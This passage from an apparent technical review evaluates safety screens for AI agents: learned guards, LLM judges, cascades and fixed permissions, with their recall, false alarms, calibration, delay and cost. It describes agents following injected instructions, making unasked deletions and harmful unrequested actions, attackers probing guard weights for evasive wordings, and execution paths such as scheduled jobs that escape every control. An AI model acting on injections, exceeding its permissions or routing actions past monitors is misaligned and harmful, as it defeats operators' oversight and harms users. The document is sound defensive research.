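The BraveGuard study tested its guards on runs by four agent models, but such tests are uncommon. DriftNet, for example, has been tested only on runs by Llama 3.3 70B.

Changing the agent can change a screen's scores even if the screen treats every kind of run as before. In the first section's invented example, the agent ignored 60 injections and followed 10. Suppose a better model ignores all 70. The screen still flags 2% of the clean payments, half of the ignored injections and 22 of the 30 unasked deletions. But its recall falls from 80% to 73% and its precision from 40% to 29%, because the agent no longer follows any injections, and the screen had caught every case in which it did. An operator who upgrades the agent should therefore compare error rates for each kind of run, since the overall figures can mislead.

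Screens that read the agent's messages are probably more sensitive to a change of model than screens that read only its tool calls. Two models may explain the same payment very differently, but both have to fill in the same fields to make it.

### One case in several formats

Changing the trace format should not change a guard's verdict, since the agent's actions stay the same. Pham and colleagues train their guard, UniGuard, on the same situations in several formats so that it learns to ignore the format.

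The dataset started with 1,000 cases, some clear and some difficult, from four public collections of chat prompts and responses. A language model then rewrote the cases as longer conversations, as runs by a single agent and as runs by several agents working together. One case is unsafe in the single-agent version because the agent picks a malicious tool, and in the multi-agent version because a reviewing agent ignores a privacy warning. The rewrites and the original prompts and responses together made 8,482 examples, about 70% of them agent runs.

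UniGuard starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard, a content guard with 600 million parameters. Its training combines three losses:

- The classification loss is the usual one, which rewards the right label.
- The contrastive loss works on the vectors that the guard computes to summarise each example. It pulls together the vectors of two versions of the same case, if they have the same label, and pushes them away from the other examples.
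- The calibration loss compares the guard's confidence in one version, $c$, with the probability $r$ that it gives to the correct label on another version of the same case.

The calibration loss for one example is

$$0.2\,\max(0,\; c - r - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\; r - c - 0.05)^2.$$

Suppose the guard is 95% confident about an agent run but gives the correct label a probability of only 65% on the chat version. The guard is evidently overconfident on this case, and the loss adds a penalty of 0.0125. If the two numbers were swapped, the penalty would be half as large, because an underconfident guard only sends more cases to a reviewer.

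Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks. ATBench has agent runs in a layout that the guard hadn't seen. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench each supply a written policy and ask whether the behaviour breaks it. The table gives F1 and then the expected calibration error, both in percentage points:

| Screen | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B (trained on agent runs) | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
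| PolicyGuard-4B (trained on policy violations) | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| DynaGuard-4B (trained on user-defined policies) | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B (UniGuard's starting point) | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (judge) | 66.5 / unknown | 81.8 / unknown | 76.9 / unknown |
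| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (judge) | 61.9 / unknown | 63.0 / unknown | 75.3 / unknown |

Specialised guards do best on the kind of input they were built for. PolicyGuard-4B leads on PolicyGuardBench but catches almost nothing on ATBench, possibly because it was built to check against a policy and ATBench has none. GPT-5.2 comes first or second on all three benchmarks, which seems to favour LLM judges over specialised guards.

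The ATBench column, however, is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 1,000 runs, 497 are unsafe, so a rule that flagged every run would have an F1 of 66.4%, the same as UniGuard and almost the same as GPT-5.2. The two models may not be flagging everything, since other combinations of precision and recall give the same F1. But much of UniGuard's 57-point gain over its starting model could come from flagging far more runs, including safe ones.

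The improvement in calibration is more convincing. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold on their own data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On ATBench, the guard decided 73% of cases, compared with 34% for a version trained without the calibration loss. That version was more accurate on the cases it decided, with an F1 of 87.5% against 75.0%, so an operator could have lowered its threshold to let it decide more. But the operator would have needed labelled runs in the new format to know this.

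Training method affected UniGuard's performance much more than model size did on the benchmarks tested. Removing the contrastive loss reduced F1 on ATBench from 66.4% to 42.6%, while larger versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less than one point.

Pham and colleagues say that they haven't shown robustness to new domains, tools, policies or kinds of multi-agent failure, and that synthetic runs may be simpler than real ones. Most of UniGuard's training examples are agent runs, so ATBench's format isn't completely new to it. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because ATBench's scenarios differ too. A cleaner experiment would be to write the same ATBench runs in two layouts and count how many verdicts change.

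Results from two papers suggest that such an experiment might find large effects. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same guards on 1,000 ATBench runs converted to a common format. AgentDoG-4B had an F1 of 87.9%, compared with 71.1% in the UniGuard paper, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had 58.3%, compared with 8.3%. The layout is only one possible reason for these differences. The two test sets also differ slightly in their number of unsafe runs, and the teams may have translated the guards' labels into "safe" and "unsafe" differently.

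### When fine-tuning doesn't carry over

A company that trains its own guard might do so on a public dataset and hope that the result works on its logs. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested a version of this by training on one dataset and testing on another. ASSEBench consists of annotated agent records and includes many ambiguous cases. Pre-Ex-Bench is synthetic, made by inserting risks into harmless plans, and asks for a verdict before anything runs. They also used R-Judge. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, with their own method, TRACE:

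| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | R-Judge | Strong | Strong |
| ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | Much worse than on its own data | Better, with precision and recall more balanced |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | ASSEBench | Collapses into nearly meaningless predictions | Still works, and far more stable |

The collapse happened in only one direction. Hong and colleagues think the fine-tuned model had learned surface patterns specific to its dataset. This is plausible for Pre-Ex-Bench because a single pipeline generated all of it. They explain the good transfer from ASSEBench to R-Judge by the similarity of the two datasets, so that result provides little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar logs.

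A high score on the original dataset did not mean that the training would transfer. In the main experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B reached 90.5% accuracy on Pre-Ex-Bench and only 80.2% on ASSEBench, but training on Pre-Ex-Bench was the one that failed to transfer.

TRACE keeps the 8-billion-parameter language model frozen and trains about 8 million parameters, which condense the whole run into 16 vectors. A second frozen model then reads the run together with these vectors. Hong and colleagues credit the condensed summary for the better transfer. Another possible explanation is that training 8 million parameters lets the system memorise fewer quirks of a dataset than training 8 billion. Comparing TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning of the same number of parameters would help separate the two explanations.

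### New tools and websites

To judge a call, a screen needs information about what the tool does with it. A "Continue" button can open an order review page on one website and charge the user's card on another. Because the buttons look the same, a screen trained on the first site would allow the click on the second.

*WebGuard* (2025) introduces a dataset of individual web actions labelled SAFE, LOW or HIGH risk according to their effect on the user. It treats generalisation to unseen websites and domains as a requirement for any useful guard. The models it tested fell short of its target of nearly 100% recall, often rating consequential actions as SAFE or LOW. A random split of such data would be misleading, because actions from one site could end up in both the training and the test set. Holding out whole websites tests a guard on new sites of a familiar kind, such as another shop, while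 holding out whole domains tests it on a new kind of site, such as a bank when it was trained on shops.

Hong and colleagues describe errors that show why new tools are hard to screen. In one run, a user asked an agent to speed up an assembly line, and the agent raised the setting from 5 to 8. The correct label is "unsafe" because the agent didn't check any safety limit, but TRACE passed the run. Nothing in the text looks like an attack, and whether 8 is dangerous depends on the machine. The opposite error happened when a user asked for an automation that would disarm a home security system whenever the user's phone joined the Wi-Fi. TRACE and the fine-tuned model both flagged it, apparently because disarming a security system sounds dangerous, even though the user had asked for it.

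A judge may have an advantage here, because a large general model has probably read about assembly lines and home automation, but it can't have read about a company's internal tools. Whether the screen is a classifier or a judge, adding a description of each tool and its limits to the input would help with cases like the assembly line.

AgentDoG performed well on ATBench, a 500-run benchmark with its own tool library. This shows that a guard can handle new tool names and descriptions, but it doesn't show that a guard can handle a real company's software.

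### New policies

A company with many policies needs a way to choose which ones its screen reads for each run. Jiang and colleagues trained their guard, RePolicy, to make this choice. RePolicy is given the run and a short description of each policy in a library. It retrieves up to five policies, reads their full text, and then gives a reason and a verdict. For the invoice assistant, it might retrieve the policy on payments but not the one on software installation.

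The guard is a general Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, further trained on more than 20,000 synthetic runs, each paired with the policy that applies to it. During reinforcement learning, the order and names of the policies changed from example to example, and the policy library included irrelevant and made-up policies, so that the guard would not learn, for example, that the third policy is usually the right one.

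Reinforcement learning raised the share of runs for which the guard retrieved the right policy from 94.4% to 98.5%. Some of that gain may come from retrieving more policies, because the average number retrieved rose from 1.9 to 3.2 and a retrieval counts as correct if it includes the right policy. The guard still picked made-up policies less than 1% of the time, so it wasn't retrieving at random.

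Jiang and colleagues averaged F1 over six benchmarks. The class sizes they give make it possible to add a rule that flags every run:

| Screen | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RePolicy-4B | Policy-following guard | 88.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Judge | 83.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Judge with open weights | 81.1% |
| Flag every run (calculated) | None | 79.8% |
| AgentDoG-4B | Trajectory guard | 79.7% |
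| DynaGuard-4B | Policy-following guard | 76.5% |

A rule that flags every run scores well because 74% of the runs are unsafe, and one of the six benchmarks has no safe runs. On another, OpenAgentSafety, the rule scores 79.1%, higher than every system in the comparison, including RePolicy at 62.8%. RePolicy does lead the other guards on this measure, but without false-positive rates an operator can't tell how it would behave on ordinary traffic.

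Selecting policies also accounts for only a small part of RePolicy's score. Supervised training raised the base model's average from 58.5% to 87.0%. With reinforcement learning, the full method reached 88.2%, and a version that didn't select policies reached 85.8%.

These results show that a guard can find the relevant policy in a library, but a company that changes a rule also needs the verdict to change with it. Jiang and colleagues vary the size of the library from 10 to 50 policies, which doesn't test that. They also assume that the library always contains a policy that fits, and they train with one correct policy per run. Real rules overlap and contradict each other, as when a company's payment limit differs from its bank's.

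The UniGuard experiments suggest that a model's ability to follow policies may be tied to its training data. When Pham and colleagues added examples based on PolicyGuardBench's training policies, UniGuard's F1 on that benchmark rose from 64.8% to 70.3%. Its F1 on DynaBench, which has different policies, rose by only 0.4 points.

The earlier test with 24 linked pairs of cases comes closer to what an operator needs, because it measures whether a model judges correctly both when an action is permitted and when it isn't. A company can run the same kind of test on its own rules, for example by taking 50 recorded payments of more than $10,000, none with a second approval, and screening each one with and without the new rule. If the guard gives the same verdict both times, it isn't following the rule.

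### The same judge prompt on models from different vendors

*AgentTrust* gave the same prompt to five judges and measured their errors on two sets of single actions, such as shell commands and cloud operations. One set has 630 actions similar to those for which the author had written fixed rules. The other has 189 newly written actions, many of which look the same whether harmless or malicious. A second person relabelled these 189 without seeing the original labels, and the new labels agreed well with the originals (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82).

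Each action has one correct verdict out of allow, warn, review and block, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that match exactly. A safe action counts as flagged if it gets any verdict other than "allow", and a dangerous one counts as missed if it gets "allow" or "warn".

| Screen | Accuracy, 189 new actions | Safe flagged | Dangerous missed | Accuracy, 630 familiar actions | Safe flagged | Dangerous missed |
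|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 91.0% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 89.7% | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% | 76.2% | 19.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% | 87.1% | 1.6% | 8.1% |

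The rules were excellent on familiar actions but poor on new ones. The strongest judges did much better on the new actions, where three of them, from two vendors, scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Those three differed by at most 3 actions out of 189, so they seem interchangeable on accuracy alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 make different kinds of errors, though. On the 630 familiar actions, Sonnet flagged 2 of the 188 safe ones and missed 27 of the 344 dangerous ones, while GPT-5.5 flagged 37 safe actions and missed 6 dangerous ones. An operator who switched from Sonnet to GPT-5.5 with the same prompt would get about 18 times as many false alarms and fewer than a quarter of the misses.

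A judge's false-positive rate on familiar actions does not predict its rate on new ones. DeepSeek flagged 1.6% of the safe familiar actions and 31.0% (18 of 58) of the safe new ones, while GPT-5.5's rate fell from 19.7% to 6.9%. DeepSeek's increase is too large to be chance, even with so few safe actions in the new set.

The author handled these differences by asking each judge for a confidence score and acting on a warning only when the score was above a threshold. A low threshold worked for the Claude judges, but GPT-5.5 needed a higher one because it flagged ambiguous actions too readily. With separate thresholds, judges from both vendors improved a system that combined rules with a judge. The author set the thresholds by hand and expects to have to reset them for a new model or vendor.

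This is the most direct evidence on changing vendors, but it is limited. One independent researcher wrote the paper and curated the cases. About half of the 189 actions are attacks or similar cases that depend on intent, whereas real traffic would be mostly harmless. The judges saw single actions, not long runs, so the test doesn't show whether they read a long history equally well. It also includes no learned guards, so it can't show that judges transfer better than guards.

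### Does written policy make a judge portable?

The usual argument that judges are portable is that their criteria are text, which any capable model can read, so an operator can give the same criteria to another model and get the same screening. The argument holds only if several assumptions are all true.

An LLM judge's prompt can be reused when the underlying model changes. *AgentTrust* used one prompt for models from three companies without retraining anything. What a learned guard has learned can't be copied from its weights into a different model, so the operator would have to train the new model on the old data, or at least train new heads for it, as Ant Group's team did with Llama Guard 3.

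The new model also has to apply the text in the same way, and the argument is much weaker on this point. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by 19 points of F1 on PolicyGuardBench when applying the same policies to the same runs. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in strictness when they gave one policy to two models. A written policy leaves a lot to interpretation, such as how much doubt justifies a block, and models resolve these questions differently. More detailed text should narrow the differences, but an operator would have to measure whether it does.

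Thresholds would also have to transfer, and the *AgentTrust* results are direct evidence that they don't. Setting new thresholds is harder when a judge's token probabilities are hidden. Pham and colleagues could not compute a calibration error for either commercial judge for the same reason.

The new model must also answer rather than refuse, and even models from the same vendor differ in this, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did in the BraveGuard study. *AgentTrust* doesn't measure refusals on live attacks but lists them among the things an operator would need to test.

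Finally, an operator's test results may not hold if the model changes. A vendor can change the model behind an interface or retire the tested version, and the prompt doesn't protect against either. None of these studies tested the same judge before and after an update, so the size of the effect is unknown. The nearest comparison is between two models from one vendor, which were given the same prompt. Of the 344 familiar actions that were dangerous, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 42 and Sonnet 4.6 missed 27. Successive versions of one model may differ less, but an operator shouldn't assume so.

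The specification of a screen therefore transfers, but its error rates don't. A company that changes vendors can still have a working judge the same day, and can reset its threshold with a sample of ordinary safe traffic. Checking that the judge still catches attacks takes longer because it requires unsafe cases. The company should keep a fixed set of labelled calls and run the judge on it whenever the model changes. The set doesn't need to be huge to reveal a large change, such as the jump from 2 to 37 false alarms on 188 safe actions.

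### Frozen weights

Operators can avoid unannounced updates by running the guard on their own machines. Jiang and colleagues have released RePolicy's weights, and UniGuard is small enough to run cheaply. If the weights and the software around them stay the same, the guard will give the same text essentially the same score next year, so a tested threshold remains valid until the traffic changes. UniGuard also gives its verdict through a classifier rather than as written text, so it can't produce a refusal or a malformed answer. Running the guard locally also keeps the logs inside the company, so it may be the only acceptable choice for an operator with confidential data.

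These advantages, however, come from open weights rather than safety training. An operator can also get a frozen version and visible token probabilities by hosting a general open-weight model as a judge. In the RePolicy comparison, the open-weight GLM-5.1 averaged 81.1%, against 83.1% for GPT-5.4 and 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the loss in quality may be fairly small. The main cost is hardware, because such models are far larger than a 4-billion-parameter guard.

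Even if the company freezes its guard, it will still replace its agent, add tools and revise its rules, and attackers will find new wordings. If it retrains the guard to keep up, all the guard's error rates can change, as they can when a vendor updates a judge, but the company can choose when to switch and test the new version first. Attackers can also download published weights. Pham and colleagues warn that adversaries could study a guard to find inputs that evade it. With a private copy, they could try thousands of wordings without the operator seeing the attempts.

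## False alarms, delay and cost in deployment

After testing a screen on its own agent's runs, a company must decide how strict to make it and which calls it should check. Both decisions depend on how rare unsafe calls are in the agent's traffic.

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 calls a month and 10 of them are unsafe. The screen has a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the rates that Anthropic published for auto mode, though from two different test sets. It catches about 8 of the 10 unsafe calls and raises about 400 false alarms on the other 99,990. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the precision is

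$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F},$$

which comes to 2%. On a test set like ScopeJudge's, where 7.7% of calls are violations, the same screen would have a precision of about 95%. The people who review its flags would find nearly all of them right in the test and 49 out of 50 wrong in production.

Higher recall would hardly help, because even a screen that caught all 10 unsafe calls would have a precision of only 2.4%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000. To show that a screen achieves that rate, the company would have to run it on about 36,000 safe calls without a single flag.

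An easier way to reduce false alarms is to screen fewer calls. In OpenAI's illustrative sample from Codex, most actions stayed within the sandbox, and the judge denied only 7 in 10,000 actions. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, only 0.07% of all actions would have been wrongly denied.

### From single calls to whole tasks

Users notice how often a screen interrupts a task, and a long task gives it many chances. If false alarms are independent, the share of safe tasks with at least one is

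$$1-(1-F)^n$$

for a task of $n$ calls:

| False-positive rate per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |

Many of the screens in the earlier comparisons flagged 10% or more of the safe cases. Those cases were often deliberately difficult, but a screen that flagged ordinary calls at that rate would interrupt almost every 50-call task.

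False alarms within a task often aren't independent. A screen that reads the prefix will reread the same suspicious email before every later call. An agent that does unusual but legitimate work, such as penetration testing, may set it off repeatedly. Suppose the average rate is still 0.4%, but all the false alarms fall in 2% of the tasks, where the screen flags one call in five. It then interrupts 2% of 50-call tasks, instead of the 18% expected if false alarms were independent, but each interrupted task has about ten false alarms.

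Auto mode stops and asks the user after three consecutive blocks. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of calls, a safe 50-call task would reach that limit about three times in a million. In the clustered example, 27% of the affected tasks would reach it. Operators should therefore count interrupted tasks directly, because the rate per call doesn't show how false alarms are distributed.

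Small samples also matter more when false alarms are counted per task, because each tool response is another chance for one. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports that AgentRedGuard, a small injection detector for tool responses, raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless responses. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 2.7%, and at that rate the detector would interrupt about three quarters of tasks with 50 tool responses.

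### Setting the threshold

Let $C_m$ be the cost of letting an unsafe call run and $C_f$ the cost of blocking a safe one. If a call has probability $p$ of being unsafe, letting it run costs $pC_m$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)C_f$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a fraudulent transfer costs the company \$10,000 and a false block costs \$2 of an employee's time, the assistant's screen should block any transfer with more than a 0.02% chance of being fraudulent. For a call that could do only \$20 of damage, the threshold would be 9%, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each tool.

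If a person reviews the flagged calls and catches only a share $h$ of the unsafe ones, a review that costs $C_a$ is worthwhile only when $p > C_a/(hC_m)$. With a perfect reviewer and a \$2 review, the threshold is again 0.02%. But paid testers in Anthropic's controlled study rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and that catch rate raises the threshold to 0.15%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that in real sessions Anthropic had flagged, manual approval was more than twice as likely as auto mode to end in a harmful action that the user hadn't asked for. This is Anthropic's analysis of its own product, but it is consistent with the study.

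All of these thresholds assume that $p$ is accurate, and a guard's raw score usually isn't an accurate probability for real traffic. One reason is the training mix. Suppose a guard is well calibrated on data that is half unsafe, and its score for a call is $s$. If unsafe calls make up a share $\pi$ of real traffic and otherwise look the same as in training, the odds become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

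If one call in 10,000 is unsafe, a call that scores 90% has only a 0.09% probability of being unsafe. The 0.02% probability threshold for transfers corresponds to a score of about 67%. An operator who set the score threshold to 0.02% would block almost every call.

This correction can't fix a badly calibrated guard. With a threshold of 67%, a guard that scores a transfer 30 points too low will pass one that should have scored 90%. The public guards in the UniGuard study had errors of more than 30 points on some unfamiliar inputs.

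An operator can instead start from the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle. If that is 20 a month out of 100,000 safe calls, the operator sets the threshold at the score that only 0.02% of safe calls exceed. Poor calibration does less harm here, because the method requires only that unsafe calls tend to score higher than safe ones. But locating the threshold takes tens of thousands of safe calls, and the method doesn't show whether the resulting recall is good enough.

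### Delay per check

Published delays vary from a few milliseconds to more than 20 seconds, mainly because some screens output one verdict while others write explanations or call a model several times. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) times two screens on the same processor and also times the agent. Its own screen decides whether to execute a call, ask the user or refuse. It writes about 78 tokens, including its reasons, and takes 1.57 seconds per step, while Llama Guard 3 writes about 3 tokens and takes 0.15 seconds. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, takes 3.75 seconds per step, so the paper's screen makes each step about 42% longer and Llama Guard 3 makes it about 4% longer.

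Two other papers measure the delay from judges that run on the operator's own hardware. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a single call to a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, which makes an average of 3.6 model calls per case. The last column of the table shows the time that 50 consecutive checks would add.

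| Screen | Timed in | Delay per check | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | *AgentTrust*, version 1 | 1.7 ms | 0.1 s |
| AgentRedGuard (142 million parameters) | *AgentRedBench* | 39 ms | 2 s |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s | 8 s |
| Qwen judge (35 billion) | *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s | 60 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 judge, over the internet | *AgentTrust*, version 1 | 1.3 s | 67 s |
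| SAFETY SENTRY | *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | 79 s |
| ProvenanceGuard (9-billion-parameter Qwen model) | *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* | 7.5 s | 6 min |

Hardware and inputs differ between papers, so only large differences in speed are informative. For instance, *AgentRedBench* reports 25 to 50 milliseconds for Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters, several times faster than the figure above. The inputs may have been shorter, or the figure may come from processing many inputs at once.

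*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) shows the same pattern within one test of guardrails for robots, measuring the time each guardrail adds to a whole episode. Rules alone add almost no time, and fine-tuned guards that make one model call per check add 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. A system in which several models debate adds 9.7 seconds, and one that reasons about every low-level action adds 22.8 seconds.

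A slower method can be less accurate. Mou and colleagues found that the checklist-based AGrail took longer than TS-Guard and was much worse at detecting unsafe calls.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compares the speed and accuracy of many content guards. Nvidia partnered on the project and makes several of the guards tested, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It ran the guards on top-end processors and sent them one chat prompt at a time, so the measured delays are probably lower than an operator would get with long agent runs on a busy server. The accuracy scores don't cover tool calls.

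### Price per check

Prices are harder to find than delays. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* reports that judging a case with a commercial model costs \$0.003 with a single direct prompt and \$0.006 with a longer one. If a case is about as long as one of the company's checks, judging 100,000 calls at the lower price costs \$300. Reviewing the 400 false alarms at \$2 each costs \$800, so a judge with fewer false alarms could be cheaper overall even at twice the price.

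Long runs cost more, because a judge that reads the whole prefix before every call reads the early steps many times. If each step adds $t$ tokens, the judge reads

$$t + 2t + \dots + Nt = \frac{tN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens over a run of $N$ calls. At 1,000 tokens per step, a 50-call run produces a record of 50,000 tokens, of which the judge reads about 1.3 million in total. To avoid this, the judge in version 1 of *AgentTrust* compares the new record with the one it has already assessed and evaluates only what changed. Leaving out tool results, as auto mode does for security reasons, also saves money.

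Small guards cost almost nothing to run. AgentRedGuard can process about 50 tool responses per second on one processor core, so 100,000 responses take about 33 minutes, which probably costs a few cents. The main expense is likely labelled data and testing. A vendor can also absorb the cost of a judge. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would stop charging users for the computation behind auto mode's judge.

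### Sending only some calls to the judge

A cascade combines the two kinds of screen. A cheap guard reads every call and clears most of them, and a judge decides the rest. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of the two checks and $q$ the share of calls that the guard passes on. The average cost per call is

$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2, \qquad q = \pi R_1 + (1-\pi)F_1,$$

where $R_1$ and $F_1$ are the guard's recall and false-positive rate. The same formula gives the average delay. A call is blocked only if both screens flag it, so

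$$R = R_1 R_2, \qquad F = F_1 F_2,$$

where $R_2$ and $F_2$ are the judge's rates on the calls that the guard has flagged.

Suppose the guard flags 95% of unsafe calls and 5% of safe ones, and the judge then upholds 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Out of 100,000 calls, about 5,000 reach the judge, which costs \$15 instead of the \$300 needed to judge every call. The cascade catches 8.6 of the 10 unsafe calls on average and raises about 250 false alarms. Unsafe calls that the guard clears never reach the judge, so a better judge could not raise recall above 95%. The guard should therefore have a low threshold, even if that means more false alarms from the guard.

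An operator can measure the cascade's error rates reliably only by testing both stages together, not by taking $R_2$ and $F_2$ from a test of the judge alone. The judge is probably more likely to flag a safe call if the guard has also flagged it, so the cascade will usually raise more false alarms than separate tests predict. Recall may also be higher than predicted, because the unsafe calls that the guard catches are probably easier for the judge to catch too.

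*Agent-Sentry* reports measurements for such a cascade. Its first two layers trace where the data in each call came from and take less than 10 milliseconds per run. They settle 96.9% of decisions and leave 3.1% to the judge. An average run has two decisions, so judging both would take 2.4 seconds, whereas the cascade averages 0.073 seconds per run, as the formula predicts. The few calls that reach the judge still wait 1.2 seconds, and the value of the saving depends on how many unsafe calls the first layers wrongly clear.

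### AgentTrust with and without a confidence gate

A first stage can instead block calls without running the judge. In *AgentTrust*, fixed rules recognise known dangerous commands, and the judge can make a lenient verdict stricter. This raises recall, but adds a false alarm whenever the judge wrongly flags a safe action.

Version 1, from May 2026, sent every action that the rules hadn't blocked to a DeepSeek-V3 judge and took the stricter of the rules' verdict and the judge's. Version 2 accepts a stricter verdict from the judge only if the judge's stated confidence is above a threshold.

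| System | Test actions | Accuracy | Safe flagged | Dangerous missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, rules only | 300 | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Version 1, judge always on | 300 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Version 1, judge always on | 630 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Version 2, rules only | 630 | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| Version 2, rules and gated judge | 630 | 98.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

The drop in accuracy from 95.0% to 88.0% makes the always-on judge look worse than it was. Accuracy counts only exact matches among four possible verdicts, and false alarms account for only 9 of the 21 additional errors. Many of the others are probably actions that deserved a warning but received a stricter verdict. The judge also reduced missed dangerous actions from 7 to 1.

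Whether that is a good trade depends on the base rate of unsafe actions. The test has 133 safe and 129 dangerous actions, so the judge is worth using there if a miss costs more than 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. With 10 unsafe calls in 100,000 and the same error rates, a miss would have to cost nearly 15,000 times as much. A miss costs the invoice company \$10,000 and a false alarm costs it \$2, a ratio of only 5,000, so the company would be better off with the rules alone.

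The gated judge in version 2 is a clearer improvement on the rules. On the 630 actions, it cut misses from 21 to 3 and left false alarms at 4. The gate may not explain all of the improvement, because the author also replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 98.3% figure also comes from the best of several settings, and the author had earlier added rules to fix mistakes on some of the same actions.

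The combination did worse on the 189 new actions, with an accuracy of about 78%, compared with about 85% for the best judge alone. The rules raised many false alarms on these actions, and the judge couldn't undo them because it could only make verdicts stricter. Rules are therefore useful as a first stage only on traffic similar to what they were written for.

Version 2 also turns some of the judge's verdicts into new rules, so that it can call the judge less often over time. In a simulation based on stored verdicts, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%. The author expects a larger drop on ordinary traffic, where most actions are obviously safe. Reusing verdicts from similar earlier actions would avoid more calls, but this was right only about 58% of the time on actions whose danger depends on intent, because the most similar earlier action often had the opposite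 label.

### Actions that never reach a screen

Recall covers only the unsafe actions that a screen checks. In the test of auto mode with vague requests, 36% of the unsafe actions were file edits that skipped the judge, so even a perfect judge would have missed them.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measure this kind of gap in *guardscope*. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool server, a direct network connection or a job left for the system's scheduler. They work out which paths a control can check from each of several positions. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers is certain to check only one. The permission checks built into the agent's harness cover five. Five other paths, including scheduled jobs and processes that keep running after the call ends, escape every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

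To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 actions on real systems and compared each control's log with a record from the kernel. With both a gateway and the harness's own checks in place, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, which included file writes and network connections, took effect unchecked. These runs covered only 4 of the 15 paths, so the results for the rest are predictions. They also stress that a check can misjudge an action.

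A control in the kernel can observe nearly all the paths, but it has much less information about each action. It might record that a process opened a file, but not which tool the agent called or what the user wanted, so it couldn't distinguish a genuine invoice payment from a fraudulent one.

### Harms that fixed permissions prevent better

A company can prevent some of the harms in the invoice example without a screen. If the assistant's account can read supplier records but not delete them, the unasked deletion can't happen. If the bank accepts transfers only to accounts on an approved list, the attacker's transfer fails however convincing the email was. These limits have no misses if they are configured correctly and there is no other route to the same result. Their false alarms are predictable because they occur when the company has a legitimate exception, such as a new supplier.

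*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several limits on an agent's tool calls, using 33 working attack variants. A list of allowed tools let through 27 variants, careful checks on the arguments of each call let through 6, and permissions tied to the user's current task let through 1. A permission system therefore has to be specific to be effective, because an agent that is allowed to use the payment tool may still make a payment it shouldn't.

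Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the task-specific permissions with two small Qwen models. The attacker succeeded in 1.3% of runs with the smaller model and 7.7% with the larger one. When the defence was instead a detector combined with marking of untrusted text, the attacker succeeded in 12% of runs with the smaller model and none with the larger, so neither defence was better for both models. The attacks in these tests were fixed. Aljumaily and colleagues expect detectors to do worse against an attacker who keeps trying, but their evidence is a simulation that assumes detectors weaken with each attempt.

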